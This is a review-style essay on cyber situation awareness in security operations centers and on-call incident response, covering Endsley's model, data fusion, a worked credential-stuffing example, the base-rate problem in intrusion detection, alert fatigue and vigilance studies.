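# Cyber situation awareness in security operations and software incident response

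## Situation awareness and the people who watch large software systems

Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a changing situation, understanding what it means and expecting what comes next. American fighter pilots back from Korea and Vietnam are said to have used the phrase for what it took to win dogfights. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, applied it to cockpits, air traffic control and power plants in the 1980s and 1990s. Cyber situation awareness is situation awareness of computer networks and software, especially when they are under attack.

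Security analysts and on-call engineers both depend on situation awareness. Security analysts work in a security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. On-call engineers, many of them with the title of site reliability engineer, keep a software service running and repair it when it fails. Neither group can see its systems directly, whereas a pilot who doubts an instrument can sometimes look out of the window. In *What is Situation Awareness?*, written for Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Nikolov (2023) writes that people who defend networks cannot use their own senses and rely on sensors placed around the network, so they also have to check that what a sensor reports is genuine.

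### Endsley's three levels

Most work in the field starts from the definition in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), which describes situation awareness as "the perception of elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (level 1), "the comprehension of their meaning" (level 2), and "the projection of their status in the near future" (level 3). Mica Endsley is an industrial engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, and her wording reflects aviation. For a pilot, the volume of space is the air around the aircraft, but a network has no such obvious edge. Nikolov draws the boundary at the system's physical location, which is awkward to apply when a company rents servers on three continents.

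At level 1, a person perceives the state of the relevant elements and how they are changing. At level 2, the person combines those elements and judges what they mean for the current goals. At level 3, the person uses that understanding to project what will happen next. Goals matter at every level because they determine which elements are relevant. A competent operator has to let goals direct attention while also letting a flashing light or a loud alarm capture it.

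Attention and working memory limit situation awareness in Endsley's model, because nobody can reason about forty readings at once. People get past this limit with a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that they use to explain and predict its behavior. An engineer who knows that the login page depends on the account database can check the database when logins fail, without considering every machine in the building. The same shortcut can mislead her if her picture is out of date. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist, argued that operators almost always have some idea of what is going on, and that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones. His essay opens *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the proceedings of a 1993 conference, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce.

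Awareness is separate from the decision a person bases on it, and both are separate from the outcome. An analyst may know exactly which server an intruder controls and then disconnect the wrong one, or have no authority to disconnect anything. A good outcome can also follow from poor awareness. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook for reliability engineers, describes an engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week and is tempted to assume, without checking, that the outside system behind the first three caused this one too. If the engineer makes that assumption and happens to be right, the repair is quick even though the engineer did not understand the situation.

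So the outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of how good people's awareness was. Gilson and colleagues list Three Mile Island and the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401 in the Everglades among accidents that resulted from a loss of situation awareness. Critics of the concept reply that such verdicts are circular if the accident is the only proof that awareness was missing. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to question people directly about the situation, as they do in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) by freezing a simulation midway.

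### Inside a security operations center

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a practical guide from an American not-for-profit research company, says there are thousands of SOCs in the world and that no two are organized in exactly the same way. A small business may give security duties to people with other jobs, while a large one may run a central team or several SOCs under a coordinating SOC. Organizations of any size can pay an outside firm to monitor their systems. Most of these arrangements follow a similar path from raw data to response.

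Situation awareness begins with data from sensors. Software on laptops and servers records which programs run and who logs in, network devices record which machines exchange traffic, and cloud platforms and applications keep their own logs. For finding and confirming an intrusion, MITRE rates data from the machines themselves above data from network traffic. Intrusion detection systems compare the data with patterns of known attacks, or with a baseline of normal behaviour, and raise an alert, a message that something may need attention. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers the logs and alerts in one place where analysts can search them. Deciding how much data to gather is difficult because collecting too little can leave out a crucial record, while collecting too much can overwhelm the tools and the people using them.

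Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. In the scheme that the trade site GBHackers reproduces, a Tier 1 analyst watches the queue of alerts, triages them (decides which deserve a closer look and how soon), checks that the sensors are healthy, and collects the context that Tier 2 needs to begin investigating. Above Tier 2 are a third tier and a manager. The same text distinguishes events, which are raw data, from incidents, which are attacks or failures that call for a coordinated response. A person has to judge what a collection of events means before anyone can tell whether to act, and most alerts never become incidents. In Endsley's terms, Tier 1 does much of the perceiving and makes a first attempt at comprehension, under time pressure and often with less experience than the other analysts.

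MITRE advises SOCs to write playbooks in advance that set out incident categories, response steps and escalation paths (how cases are passed upward), while leaving analysts free to follow their intuition. It also advises having executives sign a charter that gives the SOC authority to do its job. This authority matters to the gap between awareness and performance, because an analyst who understands an attack perfectly may still need someone else's permission to stop it.

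MITRE also uses the term "situational awareness", for five areas of knowledge that a SOC should build up over time: the organization's mission, the laws that apply to it, its machines and data, the normal behavior of its users and services, and the attackers it is likely to face. Most of this knowledge changes slowly. Endsley would class it as mental models, since analysts use it to interpret new alerts. For example, a large database export at three in the morning could be a routine backup or a theft, depending on what is normal for the organization.

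### On call

On-call engineers work from three main kinds of telemetry: logs, which record single events; metrics, which are numbers sampled over time; and traces, which follow one request through all the services that handle it. The engineers try to meet a service-level objective, a target for how well the service should work. For example, a target of 99.99 percent availability each quarter allows about 13 minutes of downtime. Google uses this calculation to explain why engineers must respond quickly, typically within five minutes for a service that users interact with directly and thirty for a less urgent one.

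A page, usually sent to a phone, alerts the engineer to a problem. At Google, a page should correspond to a symptom that threatens the objective and that the engineer can act on, and related alerts should be grouped so that one incident produces about one page. The engineer acknowledges the page, triages the problem, and either works toward a fix or escalates to colleagues and to the developers who wrote the software. An incident at Google takes six hours on average, including root-cause analysis, repair and the written review, so the company sets a maximum of two per twelve-hour shift and expects none on most days.

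Google warns in its handbook that engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the running system and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. It recommends sizing teams so that everyone takes a shift at least once or twice a quarter, and running drills in between. These practices maintain engineers' mental models of the system, though the handbook does not use that term.

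During an outage, the urgent task is mitigation, which means ending the harm to users. A full explanation can wait. Two standard moves are rollback, which returns the software to its previous version, and draining a location, which removes it from the list of places where a load balancer sends traffic. Both carry some risk. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues note in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper, that draining may be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak, presumably because the remaining locations have to absorb the load. Responders therefore need some level 3 awareness even when they choose a routine remedy.

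For larger incidents, technology companies use a formal structure adapted from emergency services, according to O'Reilly's *Incident Response*. The incident commander coordinates the response and leaves the technical repair to others. The structure in O'Reilly's *Site Reliability Engineering* includes separate responsibilities, a recognized command post, a live document on the state of the incident and a clear handoff when someone leaves. Google uses its protocol when a complex problem involves several teams, or when responders still can't tell, after some investigation, how long it might last.

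These guides come from insiders and describe how the work should go. Google's engineers also have tools and staffing that few other teams can match, so an ordinary on-call shift elsewhere may go much less smoothly.

### Supervisory control

Human factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed. On a modern flight deck, for example, the pilot enters an altitude and a heading, and the autopilot flies. The 1993 conference already had a chapter, by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, on mode error in supervisory control, the mistakes people make when they are wrong about which mode the automation is in.

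Security and on-call work fit the description closely. Monitoring software detects anomalies. Autoscalers add servers when load rises, other programs restart whatever has crashed, and firewalls block traffic that matches a rule, all without human approval. People choose the thresholds and write the rules beforehand, then handle what the rules did not cover. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter in a companion workbook, gives almost exactly this reason for having on-call engineers: most of Google's reliability teams have not yet automated all of their operational tasks, so escalations need a human contact. In Papapanagiotou and colleagues' table of autonomy levels, software does the monitoring even at the lowest level, labelled "manual", while a person investigates, chooses a remedy and carries it out.

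Operators have to keep track of the automation as well as the service, because the automation causes some of what the telemetry shows. The cases that reach them are mostly the harder ones, since the automation has already dealt with the easy ones. Some of the hardest are major outages in which no single component fails. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces this problem with the example of a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Operators may also be only partly prepared for hard cases, because people who monitor automation tend to lose awareness of the task it performs, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

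### One slow login service

A hypothetical case shows how the levels of situation awareness look to a SOC analyst and an on-call engineer. A retailer's login service slows down at 14:00 on a weekday. By 14:10, the analyst has an alert about failed logins and the engineer has a page about slow ones.

The analyst searches the SIEM and finds about 61,000 failed logins in ten minutes, where 1,500 would be usual. The extra failures come from some 9,000 internet addresses, none of which has tried more than eight times, just under the limit of ten at which the service blocks an address. She also finds 120 successful logins from those addresses, which a less careful search would have missed. Finding these facts is perception. Comprehension comes when she recognizes credential stuffing, an attack in which someone tries names and passwords stolen from other websites in the hope that people have reused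 them. The slowness hardly matters to her, because her goal is to protect accounts and the attackers now hold 120 of them. Through projection, she expects that they will soon place orders with the stored payment cards or sell the accounts, and that if she blocks the 9,000 addresses they will probably return from others. Deciding what to do is a separate step, in which she could force new passwords on the 120 customers or panic and lock out everyone.

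The engineer starts from a service-level objective that 99.9 percent of logins should finish within a second. One in five now takes more than four seconds. He sees that the error rate is flat, because the service counts a correctly rejected password as a success. The autoscaler has raised the number of login servers from 10 to 30. The account database is close to its processing limit and has 900 of its 1,000 permitted connections in use. A new version of the login software went live at 13:20.

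His level 2 awareness depends on his mental model. If he knows that every failed attempt writes an entry to the account database, he can work out that the login servers are mostly idle, waiting for the database. The autoscaler reacts to the queue of waiting requests by adding servers, which cannot help because the database is the bottleneck. For level 3, he needs to calculate that 34 servers will need 1,020 connections in two minutes, since each server opens 30 connections and the autoscaler adds two servers a minute. The database will refuse the excess, and slow logins will turn into failed ones. He should stop the autoscaler now, and he can work that out without knowing that an attack is under way.

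A more hurried engineer might notice only the 13:20 release and roll it back. Suppose he does this at 14:15, just as the attackers reach the end of their list. The graphs return to normal within a minute, and he closes the incident with a note blaming the new version. His response time is excellent, but the attackers still have the 120 accounts, and the developers spend the next day looking for a bug that does not exist.

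## What cyber situation awareness means and whose awareness it is

Since the late 1990s, the literature has mixed two meanings of cyber situation awareness: the evidence that software collects and sorts, and a person's understanding of it. When the hurried engineer rolled back the login software, the retailer's servers had already logged tens of thousands of failed attempts, but he knew about none of them. A researcher who builds detection software might say the retailer was aware of the attack because its tools had processed the evidence. A human factors researcher would want to know which person had understood it.

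### From data fusion to seven aspects

The people who brought the term to computer networks wanted better intrusion detection. Tim Bass ran a network consultancy, and Dave Gruber commanded a communications squadron at an Air Force base in Hawaii. Their 1999 article for system administrators, *A Glimpse into the Future of ID*, compared a data packet crossing the internet with an airplane crossing controlled airspace. They argued that air traffic control works because it combines fresh sensor readings with longer-term knowledge. Network defenders had only separate detectors, which missed complicated attacks.

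Bass and Gruber's remedy was data fusion, which combines reports from many different sensors into one estimate. Bass also described the scheme in a longer paper in 2000. Software filters and calibrates the raw readings, lines them up in time and gives each a weight. It then groups items that behave alike, perhaps because they share an origin or a target. Bass and Gruber call this grouping "situation refinement" and write that it provides "situational knowledge and awareness", so in their account software produces the awareness.

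Bass and Gruber also point out that if a packet takes 30 milliseconds to reach its target, the fusion has to finish in much less time than that for any defense to act before the packet lands. Nobody can read a screen that fast, so here too the awareness could only belong to a machine. But they also ask for coherent pictures that human network controllers can use, so the term covered both machine and human awareness from the start.

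In *Realizing situation awareness within a cyber environment*, Tadda, Salerno and colleagues (2006) applied a general framework for situation awareness to detecting cyber attacks. The framework combined Endsley's levels with a military model of data fusion from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, in which software refines its picture of objects, then of situations, then of threats. These stages closely resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. In *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis*, Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues (2013) give this resemblance as one reason security researchers adopted Endsley's model the way they did. Tadda, Salerno and colleagues also described metrics for evaluating systems that implement the framework. Such metrics can show how well the software works, but they don't show what an analyst using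 it has understood.

Tadda also worked with Barford, Dacier and others on *Cyber SA*, a 2010 book chapter about what a defender should be aware of. It lists seven aspects of that awareness and sorts them into three phases. The middle column of the table below applies each aspect to the attack on the retailer.

| Aspect | For the retailer's analyst | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| The current situation, including the type, source and target of an attack | Credential stuffing from 9,000 addresses against the login service | Recognition |
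| The impact, now and later | 120 accounts lost, with fraudulent orders likely to follow | Comprehension |
| How the situation evolves | Whether the rate of attempts is rising and new addresses are joining in | Projection |
| The adversary's behavior and intent | Someone who knows the limit of ten tries and stays under it | Comprehension |
| Why and how the situation came about | Customers reused passwords that thieves took from another website | Comprehension |
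| The quality of the information | Whether the login records are true, complete and fresh | Recognition |
| Plausible futures | The attackers sell the accounts, spend from them or return from other addresses | Recognition |

Barford and colleagues' grouping is odd in places. They put plausible futures under recognition and only the tracking of the situation under projection, whereas Endsley would certainly put plausible futures under projection. They may simply have swapped the two items. They also put future impact under comprehension, although it too requires a forecast. A researcher who tested "projection" with this grouping would therefore ask analysts different questions from one who followed Endsley, and the two sets of scores would not be comparable.

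Barford and colleagues leave planning and decisions out of situation awareness, as Endsley does. Their most useful addition is information quality, which Endsley's definition does not mention separately. An analyst who believes a false log entry has still perceived it correctly, so she also needs a sense of how far to trust it. Xinming Ou, one of the chapter's seventeen co-authors, asks whether a tool could ever report with 80 percent confidence that a machine is compromised.

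### A person's knowledge or a program's output

Situation awareness can mean a person's state of knowledge or, in data fusion, the output of a program that combines its inputs. Barford and colleagues lean toward the second sense when they write that awareness "is gained by a system". They count human decision makers as an indispensable "component" of that system, at least until machines can protect themselves, a prospect they describe as a distant dream.

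Husák, Jirsík and Yang (2020) take the opposite position in *SoK*, a survey of the field. They write that computers, programs and people are all part of the situation, but only people have knowledge of it. *SoK* (2026), a later review of incident response with the same short title, divides situation awareness into a technical side and a cognitive side. On the technical side, sensors collect data and software combines them. The review is about the cognitive side, in which a person makes sense of the result.

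Tyworth and colleagues illustrate the data-fusion sense with a car's satellite navigation device, which holds the route, the traffic and the fuel consumption. A researcher with this outlook would call that information the device's awareness and study how best to display it. Tyworth and colleagues object that this view treats information as awareness and so assumes that anyone who gets access to more information must understand more. They cite Air France flight 447, whose pilots reacted wrongly to faulty sensor data before the crash. They prefer a theory in which people and devices share awareness, though they concede that nobody is sure how to measure it.

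The data-fusion sense is still in use. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026), for example, treats alerts as perception, graphs that summarize linked events as comprehension, and predictions as projection. This is a reasonable way to organize a screen, since an analyst needs different information for each level, but receiving a summary graph does not mean that the analyst has comprehended the attack. Barford and colleagues were stricter even about perception, the lowest level. They write that an intrusion detection system is usually only a sensor, reporting an event that may turn out to be part of an attack.

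In an experiment, awareness can also improve in one sense but not the other. Suppose new software sorts 400 alerts into six groups, each corresponding to one attack. A study that scored only the grouping would report success, because awareness has improved greatly by the data-fusion standard. But if the analyst can't make sense of the groups and goes back to reading alerts one at a time, her own awareness is no better, or is slightly worse because of the time she lost.

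### How much of the research is about people

Research on cyber situation awareness has mostly been about tools. Franke and Brynielsson's 2014 systematic review, *Cyber situational awareness*, covered 102 articles from four scientific databases. Husák and colleagues report that most of these dealt with designing systems for awareness and with detecting and analyzing attacks. Although the idea of situation awareness came out of air combat, *Understanding and Assessment of Mission-Centric Key Cyber Terrains for joint Military Operations* (2021) reports that the review found much less work on military uses than on industrial control systems and critical infrastructure, which were widely covered.

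In 2013, Tyworth and colleagues complained that security researchers almost always cite Endsley but then study technology. The researchers assume that a better detector or display will improve the user's awareness, and they seldom check whether it does. Tyworth and colleagues' explanation was that much of this work "really is not about SA at all". To see what analysts do, they observed them in a large corporation, in government and at a student war game.

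Researchers were still making this complaint in 2020. In *Gaps and opportunities in situational awareness for cybersecurity* (2020), Gutzwiller, Dykstra and Payne draw on a literature review and their own field observations to argue that researchers should find out what cyber situation awareness is from the operators' point of view, then measure it, and then learn whether it makes a meaningful difference to security. That last question was still open two decades after Bass. The order matters because researchers can't write good questions for analysts without knowing what analysts need to know, and without good questions they can't tell whether the analysts who know more also stop more attacks.

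In a review limited to SOCs, *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review* (2022), Ofte and Katsikas found a more even balance among studies that treat awareness as belonging to individuals, to groups and to whole systems. Most of these studies use Endsley's model, though some papers that propose tools use no theory. *Cyber Situational Awareness in Security Operation Centres* (2024), by Hawash, Mokhtar and colleagues, reports much the same findings in much the same words, so it is weak as independent confirmation.

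This balance need not contradict the earlier complaints. Ofte and Katsikas classified how authors conceive of awareness, and an author can define it as an individual's state of mind but write mostly about an algorithm. They also found that the research relied too much on indirect measures, although a few of the tool papers used precise, specialized ones. The human sense seems to dominate the definitions, and the data-fusion sense the experiments. None of these reviews gives good grounds for estimating percentages.

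### A network compared with a cockpit

The volume of space in Endsley's definition helps a pilot judge what matters, because only nearby aircraft can collide with hers. Physical distance is a weaker guide in a network, where two servers in the same rack may never exchange data, while a server in Dublin may depend constantly on a database in Singapore. Soldiers have used terrain maps as a shared picture of their surroundings for centuries. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) note in *Kinetic and Cyber*, a US Army Research Laboratory comparison of conventional and cyber conflict, that no such common picture had emerged for networks.

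Nikolov, Perez and Mees (2024), in *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness*, suggest drawing the boundary by the logical connections between components. This works better than using the system's physical location, which Husák and colleagues describe as the usual boundary. For the retailer, the relevant space would be the login service, the account database and whatever calls either of them, wherever the machines are. But somebody has to know those connections, and a map of them may be out of date by the time it is finished.

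Network defenders see everything through instruments, but so do pilots in cloud, and a radar controller may go a whole shift without looking at an aircraft. The contrast with aviation that writers on networks often stress is therefore weaker than it sounds. An engineer can also send a test request to a server and see what comes back, so Nikolov and colleagues go too far in calling the network operator a passive observer. Husák and colleagues make the stronger point that every sensor in a network is itself a complicated system that an attacker can misuse or deceive, and that the defender cannot check it by looking at the network directly. An intruder who controls a server may be able to edit its logs, whereas a storm does not tamper with a pilot's altimeter.

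Husák and colleagues list the advantages of a cyber attacker, who can stay anonymous, probe from anywhere in the world and choose the time, place and tools. Security work is therefore closer to air combat, where the idea of situation awareness started, than to flying an airliner. A fighter pilot also has an opponent who tries to stay unseen, while an airline pilot deals with hazards such as storms, which do not try to hide. On-call engineers, unlike security analysts, can usually assume that misleading telemetry is the result of a bug, because a fault such as a full disk has no opponent behind it.

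Both groups face a system that keeps changing, so an engineer's mental model of it becomes outdated even if the engineer forgets nothing. An airliner's controls, by contrast, stay much the same for years, so what a pilot learned in training remains true. The retailer released a new version of its login software at 13:20 on the day of the attack, and a busy team may release several versions a week. On cloud platforms, programs are also less tied to particular machines.

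The last difference is time, which makes "near future" hard to apply. Barford and colleagues say that situations in networks usually evolve orders of magnitude faster than physical ones. Some evolve far more slowly, because an intruder may wait months before doing anything visible. A flight ends within a day, and the crew can hold most of it in mind. An analyst may need to connect a login from this morning with a strange email from the spring that a colleague on another shift dismissed. The near future might mean the next second or the next quarter, depending on which attack she suspects.

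### The unwatched dashboard and the late discovery

Suppose the retailer has a dashboard that shows connections to the account database. At 14:05 the line nears the limit and turns red, but the whole team is in a meeting and nobody looks until 14:40. During those 35 minutes the retailer had awareness in the data-fusion sense, because the software registered the problem, but not in the human sense, because nobody perceived it. The human sense is more useful here because it shows that the fix is to page someone. Husák and colleagues cite a study of pilots by Jones and Endsley in which 76 percent of situation awareness errors could have come from problems in perceiving relevant information. That category includes both failed sensors and pilots who missed what was in front of them, though, and a retailer would want to know which of the two it had.

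In the second, harder case, an analyst reading old records in June realizes that a login she saw in March and thought harmless was an intruder using a supplier's account. Her perception in March was correct, but her comprehension was wrong. If the intruder is still inside in June, she has just become aware of a current situation, three months late. If he left in April, then by Endsley's definition she has learned some history, because there is no longer a situation whose near future she could project.

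Barford and colleagues would give her more credit, because they include forensics, the reconstruction of how an attack happened, among their seven aspects. This has some merit, since she will rarely know in June whether the intruder has gone. But what she knows in June should not count toward how well she understood the situation in March. Any score for awareness should be tied to a specific time and compare what she believed then with what was both true and possible for her to find out.

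### The charge of circularity

Critics within human factors research doubted that the concept explained anything. In 1995, the psychologist John Flach made the best-known version of the objection that such explanations are circular. If an investigator blames a crash on lost situation awareness, and the crash is the only evidence of that loss, the investigator has only given the crash another name. Flach accepted the term as a label for a phenomenon worth studying but objected to treating it as a cause.

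Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety in complex systems, argued in 2004 that situation awareness is a folk model, an everyday label presented as science. Such a label replaces one broad term with another without breaking it down into anything more basic. It is also almost impossible to refute, since every error can count as a loss of awareness, and people can easily apply it to new fields. For example, a colleague who reads in an incident report that "the responder lost situation awareness" learns nothing about what the responder saw or thought.

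Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that the reasoning is no longer circular once researchers measure awareness separately from performance. In a SAGAT test, for example, they check a pilot's answers against the simulator's data, so a pilot can answer wrongly while flying well, or correctly just before making a serious mistake. Endsley made a similar defense in 2015, in *Situation Awareness: Operationally Necessary and Scientifically Grounded*. Her three levels also partly meet the demand for something more basic, because failing to see a number and failing to understand it are different errors with different remedies.

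The reply answers Flach's circle only for studies that measure awareness separately, and much of the research on networks does not. Tyworth and colleagues mention a suggestion that performance could be used to measure awareness shared across a team, on the assumption that the two rise together. This reasoning is also circular, except that it infers awareness from a success instead of inferring a loss of awareness from a crash. Tyworth and colleagues come close to the same error themselves when they describe situation awareness as including the ability to take the correct action. The indirect measures that Ofte and Katsikas criticize may have the same weakness, depending on what they measure.

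On networks, it is also harder to get an independent answer to score an analyst against. The organizers of an exercise know which machines they attacked, but defenders in a real intrusion often learn only part of what happened, so there may be no reliable account to compare with the analyst's. The criticism that situation awareness is a folk label still applies wherever the term is used without measurement, as in most incident reviews and many product descriptions.

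Situation awareness can still describe what a person knew at a stated time, which a researcher can check when the facts are available. It can help explain an error once evidence other than the error has established the gap in knowledge. The phrase "loss of situation awareness" alone provides no such evidence. A review of the retailer's incident could say that at 14:15 the engineer did not know about the failed logins, that the count was in the analyst's SIEM but on none of the engineer's screens, and that he blamed the release because it was the only change he could see. Each of these statements could be checked and found false, and the one about the screens identifies what the retailer should fix.

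## Perception: alerts, telemetry and what goes unseen

The retailer's analyst found 61,000 failed logins because the login service recorded each failure, the SIEM stored and counted the records, the count passed a threshold, and the resulting alert reached her queue. If any of these steps had failed, she would probably not have known about the attack, however attentive she was.

### From an event to a screen

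An event goes unseen unless a sensor records it, a rule or statistical model matches the record, the threshold is low enough to raise an alert, the alert enters the queue, and somebody reads it on a screen.

Some information about attacks is lost at the sensor, before it can reach an analyst. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research center in Illinois. They compared four years of network alerts with forensic reports on eleven successful attacks, and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the attacks. They had no access to alerts from software on individual machines, so the SOC may have had other ways to notice those four.

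In one of NCSA's cases, from November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server through a username that had no password. The break-in itself set off no alert. At 03:44 the compromised server began scanning outside machines, which set off the first of 1,101 alerts, and an analyst recognized the attack at 07:11. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker who had stayed quiet after getting in would have been hard to detect. The attacker's address had also scanned at least 175 of NCSA's machines a month earlier, raising five alerts that drew no attention.

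Detection rules can be too narrow or too broad. An analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said that rules based on internet addresses are unreliable because attackers change addresses. Another interviewee described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale sets off an alarm, but the SOC feels it can't switch the rule off.

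Analysts can dismiss alerts about harmless activity one by one or edit the detection rule to exclude that activity. Dismissing an alert affects only that alert, but an exclusion silences the rule for every later event that matches the exclusion, including an attack that resembles the harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay there.

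A rule can miss an attack that stays below its threshold, which is why the retailer's attackers stayed under the login service's limit. Merging alerts shortens the queue but removes detail. NCSA's monitoring tool summarizes a scan of 200 machines as one alert without listing them, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target for only 52 percent of 14.4 million alerts. They then searched the network's connection logs for the missing targets, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000, but NCSA keeps those logs for only two years.

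People can also ignore an alert that has reached the screen. Before thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool raised an alarm about their malware. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list habits of overloaded analysts, such as skimming the queue by severity and relying too much on the scores that tools assign. Analysts may then never look at an attack with a low score.

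Better displays might help, but the evidence for them is thin. *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (Jiang, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 publications and found that most of the displays supported only perception. Most of the publications also relied on toy examples and demonstrations, and industry had adopted few of the designs.

### The base-rate problem

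Even when every step works, most alerts will be false if attacks are rare enough. Stefan Axelsson worked out why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events a day and 20 of them are malicious. A detector raises an alert for 99 percent of the malicious events (its detection rate) and for 0.1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On an average day it produces:

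- 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alerts
- 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The share of alerts that are real is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 1.9 percent. Axelsson gets there with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of an attack once an alert has fired:

P(attack | alert) = (0.00002 × 0.99) / (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019

This detector classifies 99.9 percent of events correctly, yet about 98 of every 100 alerts are false. People who hear only the accuracy tend to expect far fewer false alerts because they ignore the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks), a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

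A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since it would raise the share of real alerts only from 1.94 to 1.96 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate does much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19.8 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |

In this example, the absence of an alert is reassuring because, of the about 999,000 events a day that raise none, on average only 0.2 are malicious. That figure holds only if the detector catches 99 percent of every kind of attack. Axelsson mentions a large test in which detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

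Axelsson's own example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. He treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent then produces 100 false alarms against two true ones, so again only about 2 percent of alarms are real. He concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 events. Several of the detectors he reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

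The calculation treats each event separately, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The captured server at NCSA set off 1,100 alerts in about four hours, when the average for a machine over that period was 0.14. A rule that counted alerts per machine could have singled it out. If an attack leaves ten traces, a detector with a 50% chance of missing each one will still almost certainly catch at least one, provided the misses are independent. They often aren't, because a rule that fails to match one trace of a technique may fail on all of them.

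Axelsson also had to guess how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations and factories and assumed a limit of about half of all alarms. He expected most operators to have stopped trusting a detector by that point.

### What real alert queues contain

By their own account, SOC analysts keep working even when far more than half their alerts are false. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21, for about an hour each, in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The "99%" in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate rather than a measurement. He said that 99 percent of his SOC's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them.

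Most of those alarms were also not false in Axelsson's sense. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant had happened, from benign triggers, in which the rule had correctly matched something the organization had a legitimate reason to do or allow. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is accurate, but a company that needs the old version will ignore it. A better detector would still raise that alert, so the remedy is to update the software or record the exception. This distinction may explain why SOC staff in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues did not see false positives as a serious problem.

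The sample was small, and managers helped to choose it. That study also lacks a count of alerts, which Yang and colleagues provide. They examined 14.4 million network alerts at NCSA between December 2020 and July 2022. They traced 0.01 percent to successful attacks, 27 percent to failed attempts and 49 percent to benign triggers, and couldn't explain the remaining 24 percent. The SOC blocked the sources of many alerts automatically, but that still left almost 14,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. NCSA's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a bank's alert queue might look quite different.

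More recent figures that look better are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who counted raw alerts. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector that watches a company's AI agents, removes sessions that look harmless in two tiers of screening, and passes the suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers labelled 34 percent of those sessions true positives, 17 percent real but not malicious (mostly the company's own security tests) and 49 percent false positives. Adding another filter can raise the share of real alerts in a queue even if it discards some attacks. For AI triage, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore reports both the share of attack alerts wrongly dismissed and the share of all alerts sent to analysts.

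Filters that learn from past verdicts also have difficulty with alerts that have no precedent. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 randomly chosen alerts from a SOC's December 2025 records and found that more than half had never occurred before. Analysts can still judge unfamiliar alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' verdicts were right 83 percent of the time, but they seldom justified those verdicts correctly.

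Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention and judgment caused by a stream of alerts that mostly need no action. Ndichu and colleagues propose to measure it partly by how much an analyst's accuracy falls between the start of a shift and a later time. The alert counts above can't show such a fall, and in the interviews analysts report only what they believe about themselves. Ndichu and colleagues also found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed came from production or field settings.

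### Watching for rare signals

Laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, usually find that observers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested whether this happens in network monitoring. Their 24 volunteers came from a US Air Force base in Ohio and the surrounding area. For 40 minutes, each volunteer watched internet addresses and port numbers move down a screen and pressed the space bar when the newest pair matched one already in its column. Groups of six saw either 8 or 16 updates a minute, with a match in either 5 or 20 percent of updates.

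The volunteers caught 89 percent of matches at the slow pace and 66 percent at the fast one. They caught 83 percent when matches were frequent and 72 percent when they were rare. Detection stayed at about 80 percent through the first three ten-minute periods, then fell to 69 percent in the last.

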